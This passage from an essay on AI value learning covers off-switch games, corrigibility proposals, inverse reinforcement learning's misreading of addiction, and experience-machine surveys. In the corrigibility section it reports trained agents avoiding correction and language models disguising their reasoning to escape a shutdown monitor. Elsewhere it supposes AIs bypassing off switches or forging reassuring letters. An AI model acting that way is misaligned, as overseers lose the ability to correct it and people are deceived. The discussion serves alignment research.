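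Adding an off switch along the risky route changes nothing, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it. The same error in the implant example would turn −20 into +20. The AI would still learn from Maria's refusal that she wants other things besides pleasure, and it would conclude that the implant was worth 20 to her instead of 10.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can do the same damage, and so can a wrong human model. Adam Gleave, in a comment on the post he wrote with Freedman, imagines an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes. An AI that thought hedonists were ashamed of their hedonism could explain away Maria's refusal the same way.

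Gleave also observes that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. But the failure is worse here than in most systems, because one error affects both the AI's plan and its response to people who object to the plan. Carey concludes that the theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button.

### When the human and the AI know different things

An AI may also have good reasons to act without asking. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the human is perfectly rational and that asking her carries no penalty.

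In their main example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI does not. The AI knows whether the deletion code is the old or the modern kind, and she does not. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This earns an average of 1 point per game. They earn 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, because old code does little harm on the wrong system, whereas modern code crashes the computer.

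The implant case has a similar structure, since Maria knows more about what she values and the AI knows more about what the device would do. The example suggests that a well-informed AI would skip the question when a mistake would do little harm, which is somewhat reassuring if a wrong implant would do great harm. But Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask, however high the stakes. This is the most favourable form of fully updated deference, because the AI's beliefs in this model are correct and it therefore loses nothing by deciding alone.

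Designers cannot reliably restore deference by changing how much the human or the AI knows. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, made the AI defer less often. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game AI would shut down when it should, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what she has observed. Neither condition seems safe to assume for an AI that works among ordinary people.

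### Can the AI stay open to correction?

Russell's proposed remedy is a broad prior, which gives some probability to every set of preferences people might have. Under Bayes's rule, a hypothesis that starts above zero never reaches exactly zero, so evidence can in principle always make it more likely again. But the table above shows that the AI stops asking well before it reaches certainty. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that Maria wants only pleasure, and its human model implies that each of seven independent actions is twice as likely if she does. The odds rise to 128 to 1, and the probability passes 0.99. If the human model is wrong, a broad prior does not prevent this mistake. Enough evidence of the right kind could still reverse it, but the AI may have stopped looking by then.

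Designers could also make the AI uncertain about the human model. The AI would then consider that Maria's behaviour might be a poor guide to her wishes, and would draw weaker conclusions from it. This uncertainty helps only if the AI expects that asking could resolve it. Otherwise, the AI will act on its average estimate.

How the AI interprets people's actions can matter as much as its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one stage, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows one at the side or on top. A standard learner assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Under that assumption, the probability that she puts a block at the side is one if she wants the right shape and one half if she wants the wrong one, so when she does this,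 the learner's odds on the right shape double.

If the robot initially gave the right shape a probability of 0.25, it now gives it 0.4 and still finishes the wrong one. Putting a block on top would only have strengthened its belief in the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for the wrong shape, nothing she can do at that point will stop it from finishing that shape, no matter how rational it assumes she is.

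Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative robot assumes that the human knows how it will react and chooses her move to inform it. A block at the side is a clear signal because someone who wanted the other shape would have no reason to risk being misunderstood. For a certain class of games, they prove that the human can convey any of the candidate goals in one move, whatever the robot believed at the start. Maria's refusal could work this way if the AI treated it as a deliberate message. But what she wants must be among the candidate goals, and the tests involved only simple block-building.

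### Deference that does not depend on doubt

Carey suggested making the AI obey shutdown commands directly, whatever it believes. In his game, a hard-coded switch restores a positive average score of 0.9 points. The problem returns if the AI can bypass the switch. Giving it as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing helps if bypassing the switch leaves it worse off, but fails if doing so brings even a trivial gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

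More recent designs try to remove the AI's incentive to bypass the human. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an AI five separate objectives, in order of priority: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and being useful. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in usefulness can outweigh a failure to wait. If usefulness is always between −20 and 20 points, the weight on waiting must be more than twenty times the weight on usefulness, with a further margin for truthfulness and caution. Such an AI would wait for Maria's answer even if it were 99.9 per cent sure that she wanted only pleasure. Nayebi proves this for a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game, with a weaker guarantee for longer games in which the AI has learned its objectives imperfectly. Engineers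 would still have to train each objective well enough for the guarantee to mean much.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to convert almost any goal into one that leads an AI to accept changes. The AI is first given the ability to refuse a change without losing anything, so it has no reason to put effort into preventing one. For each action, it then receives the reward it would have expected if it had refused all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them, so it gains nothing by refusing. In simulated grid worlds, ordinarily trained agents avoided correction, while agents with converted goals accepted it. With language models, prompts based on the same idea sharply reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to escape a monitor that could shut them down.

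An AI that was confident of hedonism and had a goal of Hudson's kind would let engineers stop the operation or change its goal, but it would have no particular reason to ask Maria's permission first. If the implant were irreversible, correction would protect her only if someone noticed the plan in time.

In a third approach, the AI learns when to ask. In Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or check. Both learn from rewards that penalize safety violations and interruptions. In a grid world with lava, the AI learned to ask near the lava and the human to check there. They avoided every violation, even though the human knew nothing about the task and only picked random moves that stayed out of the lava. Overman and Bayati also trained pairs of language models on more realistic tasks, such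 as granting access to a smart lock, and violations fell. The method relies on designers knowing what to penalize. Lava is easy to label, but an AI would learn to ask about pleasure implants only if someone had already marked unwanted ones as violations.

If an AI defers regardless of what it believes, the outcome depends more on the person's answer. Nayebi proves that an AI can satisfy the formal requirements for accepting shutdown and still leave people worse off on average. To rule this out, he assumes that the human refuses whenever refusing would be better for her. But a man in the middle of a heroin craving might agree to a pleasure implant he would otherwise reject, and an AI that relied only on his answer would install it.

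## Would addiction and pleasure-seeking lead a learner to conclude that people mainly want pleasure?

A man's daily life may give an AI years of misleading evidence, far more than the one bad answer he gives by agreeing to an implant during a craving. Many people smoke, drink, gamble or overeat every day, often while saying they wish they didn't, and an AI that learns by watching them has to decide what this behaviour shows about what they want.

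### How a learner reads a habit

To get from what someone does to a reward function, inverse reinforcement learning needs a human model. One of the most common, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people tend to choose what is best for them but sometimes slip. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the standard formula for the probability that someone takes an action a:

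P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a now and chooses as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. β measures how reliably she chooses the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose Tom takes a drug on nine days in ten. For a choice between two actions, the formula implies that the natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in Q. The odds are 9 to 1, so with β = 1 the learner concludes that taking the drug is worth about 2.2 more to Tom than going without. If he visits his sister on six weekends in ten, the same calculation makes a visit worth about 0.4 more than staying at home. To the learner, the drug then seems to matter to Tom more than five times as much as seeing his sister,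 and more months of the same behaviour would make it more confident of this.

The Boltzmann model assumes that mistakes are random, so it implies that whatever someone chooses most often is what she values most. Russell points out that a machine that assumed perfect rationality might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that she preferred to lose. The Boltzmann model can treat one blunder as a slip, but if she fell into the same trap every week, it would treat that as a preference.

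What people choose can be very different from what they want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and receives the tray she does not point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats even though they understand the rule. A learner that took the pointing as a considered choice would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. Recommendation systems trained on clicks make a similar inference from behaviour, and a later section describes the results.

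### Paying to be locked out

Suppose Tom once pays a friend to lock the drug away for a month. The learner has two possible explanations of his behaviour: he wants only pleasure and acts rationally (probability 0.8), or he values his health and has weak self-control (probability 0.2).

Both explanations predict his drug use equally well, so observing a thousand days of it would not change their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. But the payment is more likely under the second explanation. A rational man who wants only the pleasure of the drug has little reason to pay to lose it, so the first explanation gives the payment a probability of 0.02. A man who values his health and expects to give in tomorrow has a good reason to pay today to prevent that, so the second gives it 0.5. Since 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the probability that he wants only pleasure falls to 0.016/0.116, or about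 0.14, and the probability that he values his health rises to about 0.86.

This would change what the AI did. Suppose that, as with Maria, a pleasure implant is worth +10 to Tom if he wants only pleasure and −20 if he does not. The expected value of giving him one without asking then falls from +4 before the payment to about −16 after it.

The learner can draw this conclusion only if it started with weak self-control as a possible explanation. Under the Boltzmann model, people always aim for the best available option and miss it only by accident, so a learner using only this model would treat the payment as a one-in-fifty slip. More evidence would not help, because Bayes's rule never raises a probability from zero.

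There is also a third explanation, which the example leaves out. Tom might want only pleasure and have weak self-control. He could expect the drug to bring him more misery than enjoyment over the coming year, and pay to avoid it for that reason. Suppose the learner takes 0.2 from the first explanation and gives it to this one:

| Explanation | Before the payment | Probability of paying | After the payment |
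|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only pleasure, acts rationally | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Wants only pleasure, weak self-control | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Values health, weak self-control | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The total probability that Tom wants only pleasure now falls from 0.8 to about 0.53 rather than to 0.14. The payment is strong evidence that he has trouble controlling himself but much weaker evidence about what he was trying to protect.

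### Modelling people who give in to temptation

To include weak self-control in a prior, researchers need a precise description of it. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Skalse and Abate note that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. It multiplies the value by 1/(1 + kt), which drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

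Their example is a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Exercise is then immediate and counts in full, so carrying on is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she goes home, having paid to join without getting any benefit. An exponential discounter would never reverse her plan like this, because each step of delay shrinks every reward by the same factor.

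In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built this kind of inconsistency into a preference learner. They distinguished two types of hyperbolic discounter. A naive one expects to keep ranking her options as she does now, while a sophisticated one foresees her own lapses. In their example, both would rather eat at a vegetarian café, but the short route passes a donut shop. The naive walker takes it and ends up eating donuts, while the sophisticated walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Like Tom with his payment, she gives something up to keep temptation out of reach.

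The learner considered many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and levels of random error, and used Bayes's rule to work out how well each explained what it saw. In the main test it saw three trips, in which the walker ate at the donut shop twice and reached the café once, by the detour. The learner put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. A learner that did not allow for inconsistency concluded that she preferred donuts and had to treat the café trip as a random error. When Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café.

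So a learner with a better model of humans need not conclude that people value most what they choose most. But the result is modest. Both figures are close to a half, and because the walker was imaginary, the learner could be compared only with human guesses, not with what anyone really wanted.

The other experiments suggest that people recognize temptation best when they already know what someone wants. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the walks after earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café. These people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. People who saw a walk without that history more often suggested that the walker held a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open, or simply liked the place where she ended up. An AI trying to find out whether people mainly want pleasure would also start without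 that history.

Still, mistakes can be informative. A naive walker who heads for the café but turns aside for donuts at the last moment shows that she values the café more, but not by enough to resist the donuts. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a learner that correctly models people's irrationality can gain extra information about their rewards from it, but one that wrongly assumes they are rational can end up with worse estimates than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior.

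Even a learner that understood temptation perfectly might need evidence beyond a person's behaviour, such as her answers to questions. Skalse and Abate prove that when someone discounts non-exponentially, her behaviour generally does not contain enough information about her reward function to identify the best policy for her, whatever the algorithm and however much behavioural data it has.

### Separating what people want from how they go wrong

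Temptation is only one kind of error, and a learner that has to discover people's errors as well as their preferences faces a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using a reward function R and a planner p. The planner includes all her reasoning, skill and bias, and turns R into a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation. The learner has to find a p and an R for which p(R) = π.

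The paper makes the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows the person's policy, π, completely. The learner can then predict everything she would ever do, so watching her for longer would not help. Even then, every reward function R fits her behavior, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that in any reasonable programming language, three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

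- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs π anyway.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the largest immediate reward.
- She is penalized for doing exactly what she does, and she always takes the smallest immediate reward.

This is because any program for a fitting pair can also produce π, and turning π into one of these pairs takes only a few extra lines of code.

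We can also reverse every reward in a sensible account of someone, and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given, without changing the behaviour the account predicts. When Maria gives up a concert to sit with a sick friend, she may care about her friend and be fairly good at acting on it. She could instead want her friend to be lonely and be hopeless at bringing this about, an explanation barely longer than the first. Or she may want only pleasure and be bad at pursuing it.

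Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that the sensible account of a person is much more complicated than the absurd ones, though their conclusion that a preference for simplicity would lead the learner astray depends partly on this claim. They argue that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can change what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

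These points show that a sensible account of human behaviour is complicated, but the behaviour itself is complicated too. If people have goals and flawed ways of pursuing them, the shortest program that produces their behaviour might have that same structure. Even then, the argument about reversed rewards holds, because the reversed account would be almost as short.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a learner given a few of them and enough data could infer the rest. One might be that people are rarely wrong about everything. Another might be that the plans a person makes calmly are better evidence of what she wants than her actions when the drug is in front of her.

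Some evidence supports this middle course. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), algorithms that learned a demonstrator's biases recovered more of the available reward than ones that assumed the demonstrator was perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. But better prediction alone is not enough. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out that people attribute preferences to someone to work out what would satisfy her, and the most convenient way to predict her may not help with that. For example, a learner could predict to the minute when Tom will take his next dose without knowing whether to bring him the drug or hide it.

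Shared assumptions would easily rule out the hypothesis that Maria wants her friend to be lonely, since hardly anyone explains behaviour that way. The hedonism hypothesis is harder to rule out, because people do sometimes say that someone was kind only because it made him feel good.

### Wanting without liking

A learner might make more progress by looking at the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he holds those cards. She makes the same call whether she wants to win or lose. Someone who could see whether her decision came from the cards or from Bob's manner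 could tell which motive she had, provided they knew what the different parts of the process meant.

The self-stimulation experiments that gave wireheading its name seem at first to provide this kind of evidence, and to favour hedonism. In *Are wireheads happy?*, Scott Alexander describes how animals and people with current running into the brain's reward areas become upset when it stops and will do anything to get it back. The current brings no food, company or achievement that the subject could want instead. A learner using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the subject valued the stimulation more than almost anything else, and might suppose that this was because it felt so good.

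Work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others undercuts that last step. Sotala quotes Berridge's distinction between liking, which is close to how pleasant something tastes, and wanting, which is closer to "appetite or craving". The two usually occur together but depend on partly separate brain processes.

Researchers can measure liking in animals by their facial reactions. As Luke Muehlhauser explains in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), rats lick their lips at tastes they like and gape at very salty ones. Their reactions change with their needs, much as human enjoyment does. Hungry rats react more strongly to sweetness than full ones. Rats short of salt lick their lips at a solution that would otherwise make them gape, and people short of salt report enjoying it.

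With this measure, experimenters can change wanting and liking separately. Muehlhauser reports that mice with raised levels of the brain chemical dopamine work harder for sweet food and are harder to distract from it, but show no more sign of enjoying it. In people, drug-induced rises in dopamine go with higher ratings of wanting more of a drug, but not of liking it. People whose dopamine has been blocked or depleted want cocaine and amphetamine less but still find them pleasant. Alexander describes rats that ate as much as before, but without licking their lips, after researchers disabled their liking system. When the researchers disabled wanting instead, the rats seemed to enjoy food but made little effort to get it.

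The rats short of salt showed the brain activity associated with wanting on their first encounter with intense salt in that condition, when they had never experienced it as pleasant. This is also evidence against the view, which a hedonist might hold, that an animal wants something because it remembers enjoying it.

Alexander concludes that someone who went to the trouble of having an electrode fitted for wireheading might end up unhappy, with only an overpowering urge to keep the current on. This has not been established for self-stimulation, since the experiments that separate wanting from liking mostly concern food and drugs. But because it is possible, a learner that sees a rat press a lever all day can conclude only that the rat wants the stimulation. The learner would need separate evidence that the rat enjoys it, as it would with Tom and his drug.

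This weakens the case for the hedonism hypothesis without removing the danger. A learner that equates choice with preference doesn't need to believe that Tom is seeking pleasure. It can conclude that he wants the drug, or the current, for its own sake and supply as much as possible. He would then have the compulsion without even the bliss. (The case where the AI creates the craving, by giving the first dose, comes up in a later section.)

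Sotala tentatively suggests that a learner could give more weight to liking, because wanting something without liking it looks more like a compulsion than a value. This would also respect the wish of an addict who would rather not want the drug. Alexander sees a risk in this direction too, because an AI that went too far towards liking would still be wireheading people, only with the probe in a different place.

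In his full proposal, Sotala suggests that people come to value the kinds of situation in which they have found reward, and then value them for their own sake. On this view, Tom's pleasure helps to show the learner that he values his sister's company itself. An AI that understood him this way would have no reason to replace his sister with an electrode. Whether a learner would describe his values this way, rather than in terms of the feeling alone, again depends on its assumptions.

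Muehlhauser goes further and concludes from the neuroscience that people desire more than pleasure. The evidence does show that something besides pleasure drives behaviour. But a hedonist can reply that a craving is merely an urge, and that when people think about what they want for its own sake, they still choose only what they would enjoy. One reader of Muehlhauser's essay suggested instead that people want the dopamine as well as the pleasure, so a proper wireheading machine would stimulate both systems. This gives up the claim that people want only pleasure, but it implies that an implant could still supply everything they want.

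### Sacrifice, and the hedonist's explanation of it

Behaviour that reduces a person's own pleasure is more direct evidence against hedonism. Parents lose sleep for years for their children, and people give money anonymously. Maria missed her concert, an outcome to which the learner had assigned half the probability if she wanted only pleasure.

A hedonist would dispute that estimate. Maria might have felt guilty at the concert, or enjoyed the thought of being a good friend. If so, someone who wanted only pleasure would also have stayed with her friend.

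The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that this kind of explanation confuses pleasure that accompanies a desire with pleasure as the object of the desire. A reader of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* quotes a passage in which Moore allows that pleasure may be present whenever someone desires something. The thought of her friend's relief may please Maria as she decides, but it doesn't follow that she is aiming at her own pleasure. People often pursue a thing without thinking about how getting it will feel. Moore's distinction seems right, but a learner that sees only Maria's actions cannot observe her aim.

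The learner can, however, lower its confidence in hedonism if only some versions of the theory make a person's sacrifices likely. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.8 that Maria wants only pleasure, and thinks her main pleasure is equally likely to come from food, praise, comfort or helping her friends. Each sacrifice she might make for her friends has a probability of 0.05 under the first three versions and 0.4 under the last. It also has a probability of 0.4 under the rival hypothesis, that she cares about her friends for their own sake. Averaged over its four versions, hedonism gives the first sacrifice a probability of about 0.14, so after seeing it the learner lowers the probability that she wants only pleasure from 0.8 to 0.58. After a second sacrifice, that probability falls to 0.51.

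But it never falls below 0.5, because by then the learner has almost ruled out the first three versions, and the remaining one predicts every further sacrifice exactly as well as the rival does. Even after watching a woman help her friends all her life, the learner would not know whether she loves her friends or the feeling of helping them.

At 0.5, an implant given without asking is still worth −5, so the learner would leave her alone. It would do so because the possible harm is large, without having worked out what she wanted. If the implant were worth +30 to a hedonist instead of +10, the same evidence would favour operating.

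Sacrifices that end in death should be harder for a hedonist to explain, since someone who dies to save a stranger has no time to enjoy having done it. A hedonist can answer that the person could not have borne the guilt of surviving, or acted in a moment of confusion. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some combination of motive and error will always fit the behavior. Most people would find these explanations strained, and so would a learner that judged explanations the way they do.

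## Do people value experiences or states of the world, and can a learner tell?

A learner that had ruled out hedonism might still alter people's brains, because people can want mental states other than pleasure. Leila has a son with asthma at a boarding school abroad. She may want him to be well, or she may want to believe that he is. If she wants the belief, an AI could give it to her by altering her brain, or simply by forging cheerful letters from the school.

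In ordinary life, both wishes lead her to do the same things. She rings the school every evening, pays for his medicine and sits up with him when he is home with a cough. This is because she cannot simply choose what to believe. If she paid someone to forge the letters, she would remember paying, so they would not reassure her. Her best way to believe her son is well is to help him get well and then check. As with Tom's drug use, watching more of the same behaviour would not tell a learner which explanation is right.

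A few choices provide slight evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose the hospital sends Leila her son's test results. A mother who wants her son to be well opens the letter with probability 0.9, since she may need to act on it. One who wants to believe he is well opens it with probability 0.6, hoping for reassurance. If Leila opens it, the probability that she wants him to be well rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. For a much clearer test, someone would have to offer to make her believe he is well without making him well, and make her forget the offer.

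### The experience machine

Robert Nozick imagined such an offer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his later version, in which you plug in for life and forget having done so. Other people can plug in too, so you don't have to stay unplugged for their sake. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel.

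Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, but for a preference learner, people's answers to the thought experiment matter only as evidence of what they want.

Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2014), 79 people considered a version close to Nozick's original, and 16 per cent said they would plug in. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 13 per cent of 1,642 philosophers said they would enter and 77 per cent said they would not. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the machine breaking down. Some said they had responsibilities to others. Refusals like these are poor evidence that someone values reality for its own sake.

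### Status quo bias

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to enter an experience machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. To test this, he told students to imagine that their lives so far had come from such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives. When real life meant a maximum security prison, 13 per cent chose it, and when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did. Each version had only 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student.

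The reversal doesn't remove the bias. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that it makes the machine the status quo, so the bias now favours staying in it. If the bias were all that mattered, nearly everyone should have stayed, yet about half left in two of the three versions. De Brigard (2025) still gives reality little weight in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adding risk aversion as another possible reason for refusing the machine and observing that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

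Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine, and he must now choose one for the rest of his life. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent said he should choose the machine.

In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) breaks down the rise from Nozick's version. Removing irrelevant details added about 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's life between machine and reality added another 12. If only the last change reduces status quo bias, the bias accounts for less than a third of the rise. If choosing for a stranger also reduces it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, the bias could account for up to 60 percent.

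Rowland objects that Boris's machine life was far more enjoyable than his real one, so someone who valued both pleasure and reality could still recommend it. In his own version, Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. Status quo bias should matter little here, since Boris has again spent half his life in the machine and half in reality. Critics object that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 explained their choice by saying so.

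A more serious problem is that Boris loses nothing by choosing reality in this version. Someone who was 99 per cent sure that only experience matters should still choose reality, in case they were wrong. Rowland's result suggests that most people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much. Weijers's result suggests that many would give up reality for enough pleasure, which is what a pleasure implant would offer.

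### Pills, friends and false beliefs

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with two pills. They found that 29 per cent of people would plug into the machine, 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasurable experiences, and 89 per cent would take one that improved their abilities. A pill disrupts someone's life less than the machine does, so weaker status quo bias may explain part of the rise from 29 to 53 per cent. But the popularity of the second pill suggests that people don't object to change as such.

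Like the experience pill and unlike the experience machine, an electrode in a pleasure centre changes how someone feels without replacing the world she perceives. Surveys about the machine may therefore overstate how many people would refuse a pleasure implant.

A 2021 study by Kelly Inglis suggests the opposite. She asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure, and only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future to aim for. That future is radically different from the present, so status quo bias would make people much less likely to favour it. They may also have answered on moral grounds.

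People may refuse the machine because they would lose particular people, rather than because they care about reality in general. In Weijers's newer surveys, 42 per cent of 140 Americans would accept a permanent place in a machine. In a second version, where all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again, 68 per cent of 101 people would accept. The first version is still biased towards reality, while in the second much of the status quo has already gone.

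Basil Smith, another philosopher, argues that what looks like status quo bias may be a reasonable wish to keep the people and places one values. An AI learning Leila's preferences should give her refusal of the machine less weight if it comes from bias, but should respect it if she refuses because she would lose her son. Yet many people in the second survey seemed content with simulated copies once the real people were out of reach.

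Economists have also studied smaller choices, where nobody has to give up a whole life. In *Red or Blue Pill?*, Arrieta and Bolte (2023) designed an experiment in which participants choose for another participant, Alex, whose beliefs about what he receives can differ from the truth. Status quo bias should have little effect, since neither option is anyone's present life. In Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, which reports choices of this kind, 42 per cent of participants cared only about what Alex actually received, 22 per cent cared only about what he believed he received, and 29 per cent cared about both.

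People seem to differ, and an AI that assumed everyone shared the majority's preferences would be wrong about many of them. If it instead served each person's own preferences, it would keep most people out of an experience machine but should let a willing minority in.

### What a learner could infer from an answer

Suppose an AI thinks Leila is equally likely to care about reality or only about experience. It asks whether she would enter the machine, and she refuses. If the AI's model of humans leaves out status quo bias, the AI might expect her to refuse with probability 0.9 if she cares about reality and 0.1 if she doesn't. Her refusal then raises the probability that she cares about reality to 0.9. If the model includes the bias, the chances of refusal might be 0.95 and 0.6, and her refusal raises that probability only to about 0.61.

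The AI could then ask the reversed question: would Leila leave a machine she was already in? If she cares about reality, she might say yes with probability 0.5, because the bias now favors staying. If she cares only about experience, that probability might be 0.05. If she says yes, the probability that she cares about reality rises to about 0.94. Asking both questions helps because the bias shifts her answers in opposite directions.

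This works only if Leila has a settled preference for the AI to find. Guido Löhr gave philosophers several versions of the story, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that their answers were inconsistent, though slightly less so than other people's. If Leila's answer also depends on the wording, the AI may have to conclude that she hasn't decided.

### Perceptions, states and a person's picture of the world

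Designers also have to decide what the learner's reward function scores. If it scores what Leila perceives, the AI gets the maximum reward whenever she sees a healthy boy on a video call, so it has no reason to prefer a real call to a generated one.

If the AI scores states of the world, the boy's lungs can count directly, and a fake call adds nothing to the score. The assistance game works this way, since its reward depends on the state and the players' actions. But the state of the world includes Leila's brain, so the AI may still consider the hypothesis that only her brain matters to her. In the basic game, both players see the whole state, so neither has false beliefs about it. Human raters, though, often see only part of what an AI has done, which a later section considers.

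Leila wants "my son" to be "well", which neither option quite captures. She has never thought about the detailed state of his airways. "My son" and "well" are ideas in her own picture of the world, and to act on them, the AI has to work out what they refer to in its own, probably more detailed, picture. AI safety researchers call this the pointers problem.

Suppose a mother in 1850 believes that foul air causes cholera and asks an AI to clear the smell from her son's room. If the AI aimed to make things look right according to her beliefs, it could freshen the air and let him drink infected water. An AI that understood she cared about her son's actual health would boil the water. It would have to keep her idea of her son's health while correcting her theory of disease.

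Some preferences may be about things that don't exist. If a widow wants her husband's spirit to be at peace, and there are no spirits, the AI can only change whether she believes it is at peace. A learner that always tries to give her some form of what she wants could end up manipulating her beliefs.

We also have a theoretical reason to expect people's desires to concern the world as they picture it, and not only their own feelings. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* proposes that the brain learns a model of the world and attaches desires to parts of that model. A reward signal changes those desires when something turns out better or worse than predicted. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts reward and comes to want candy. Years later, she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. But she can already predict it from the candy, so the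 reward doesn't surprise her and she doesn't come to want the signals.

On this account, Leila judges forged letters by what she knows before she receives them, including that they would not help her son breathe. She would reject them even though they would satisfy her completely once she believed them. The essay concludes that nearly everyone has a "weak wireheading drive", meaning that they want to feel good, other things being equal, but that hardly anyone wants only this. It supports this conclusion with a model of the brain rather than an experiment, and acknowledges that the relationship between pleasure and the brain's reward signal is complicated.

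### Russell's definition and his remark

Stuart Russell has described the purpose of AI in two ways that have different implications in Leila's case. One is to realize people's preferences over complete futures, so a future in which her son recovers without her knowing can count for more than one in which he is dead and she believes he is well.

The other description comes from Russell's account of listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Metro in 2014. *AI and Uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". Read literally, this would make the happy, deceived mother the better outcome, at least if her son's death affected nobody else's experience. An AI built for this purpose would still have to learn which experiences people liked, but it could never learn that Leila wanted something beyond experience.

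Treating the remark as a specification would be unfair. Russell was recalling how an idea came to him, he qualified it with "in some sense", and his three principles define the machine's objective in terms of preferences. For him, the experience of singing in a choir may also include the fact that other people are really there. Still, the comparison shows how easily a designer could limit what a learner can discover.

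Russell's definition does not rule out wireheading either, since someone's preferences over complete futures may depend only on how those futures feel to her.

### Which of our values should an AI learn?

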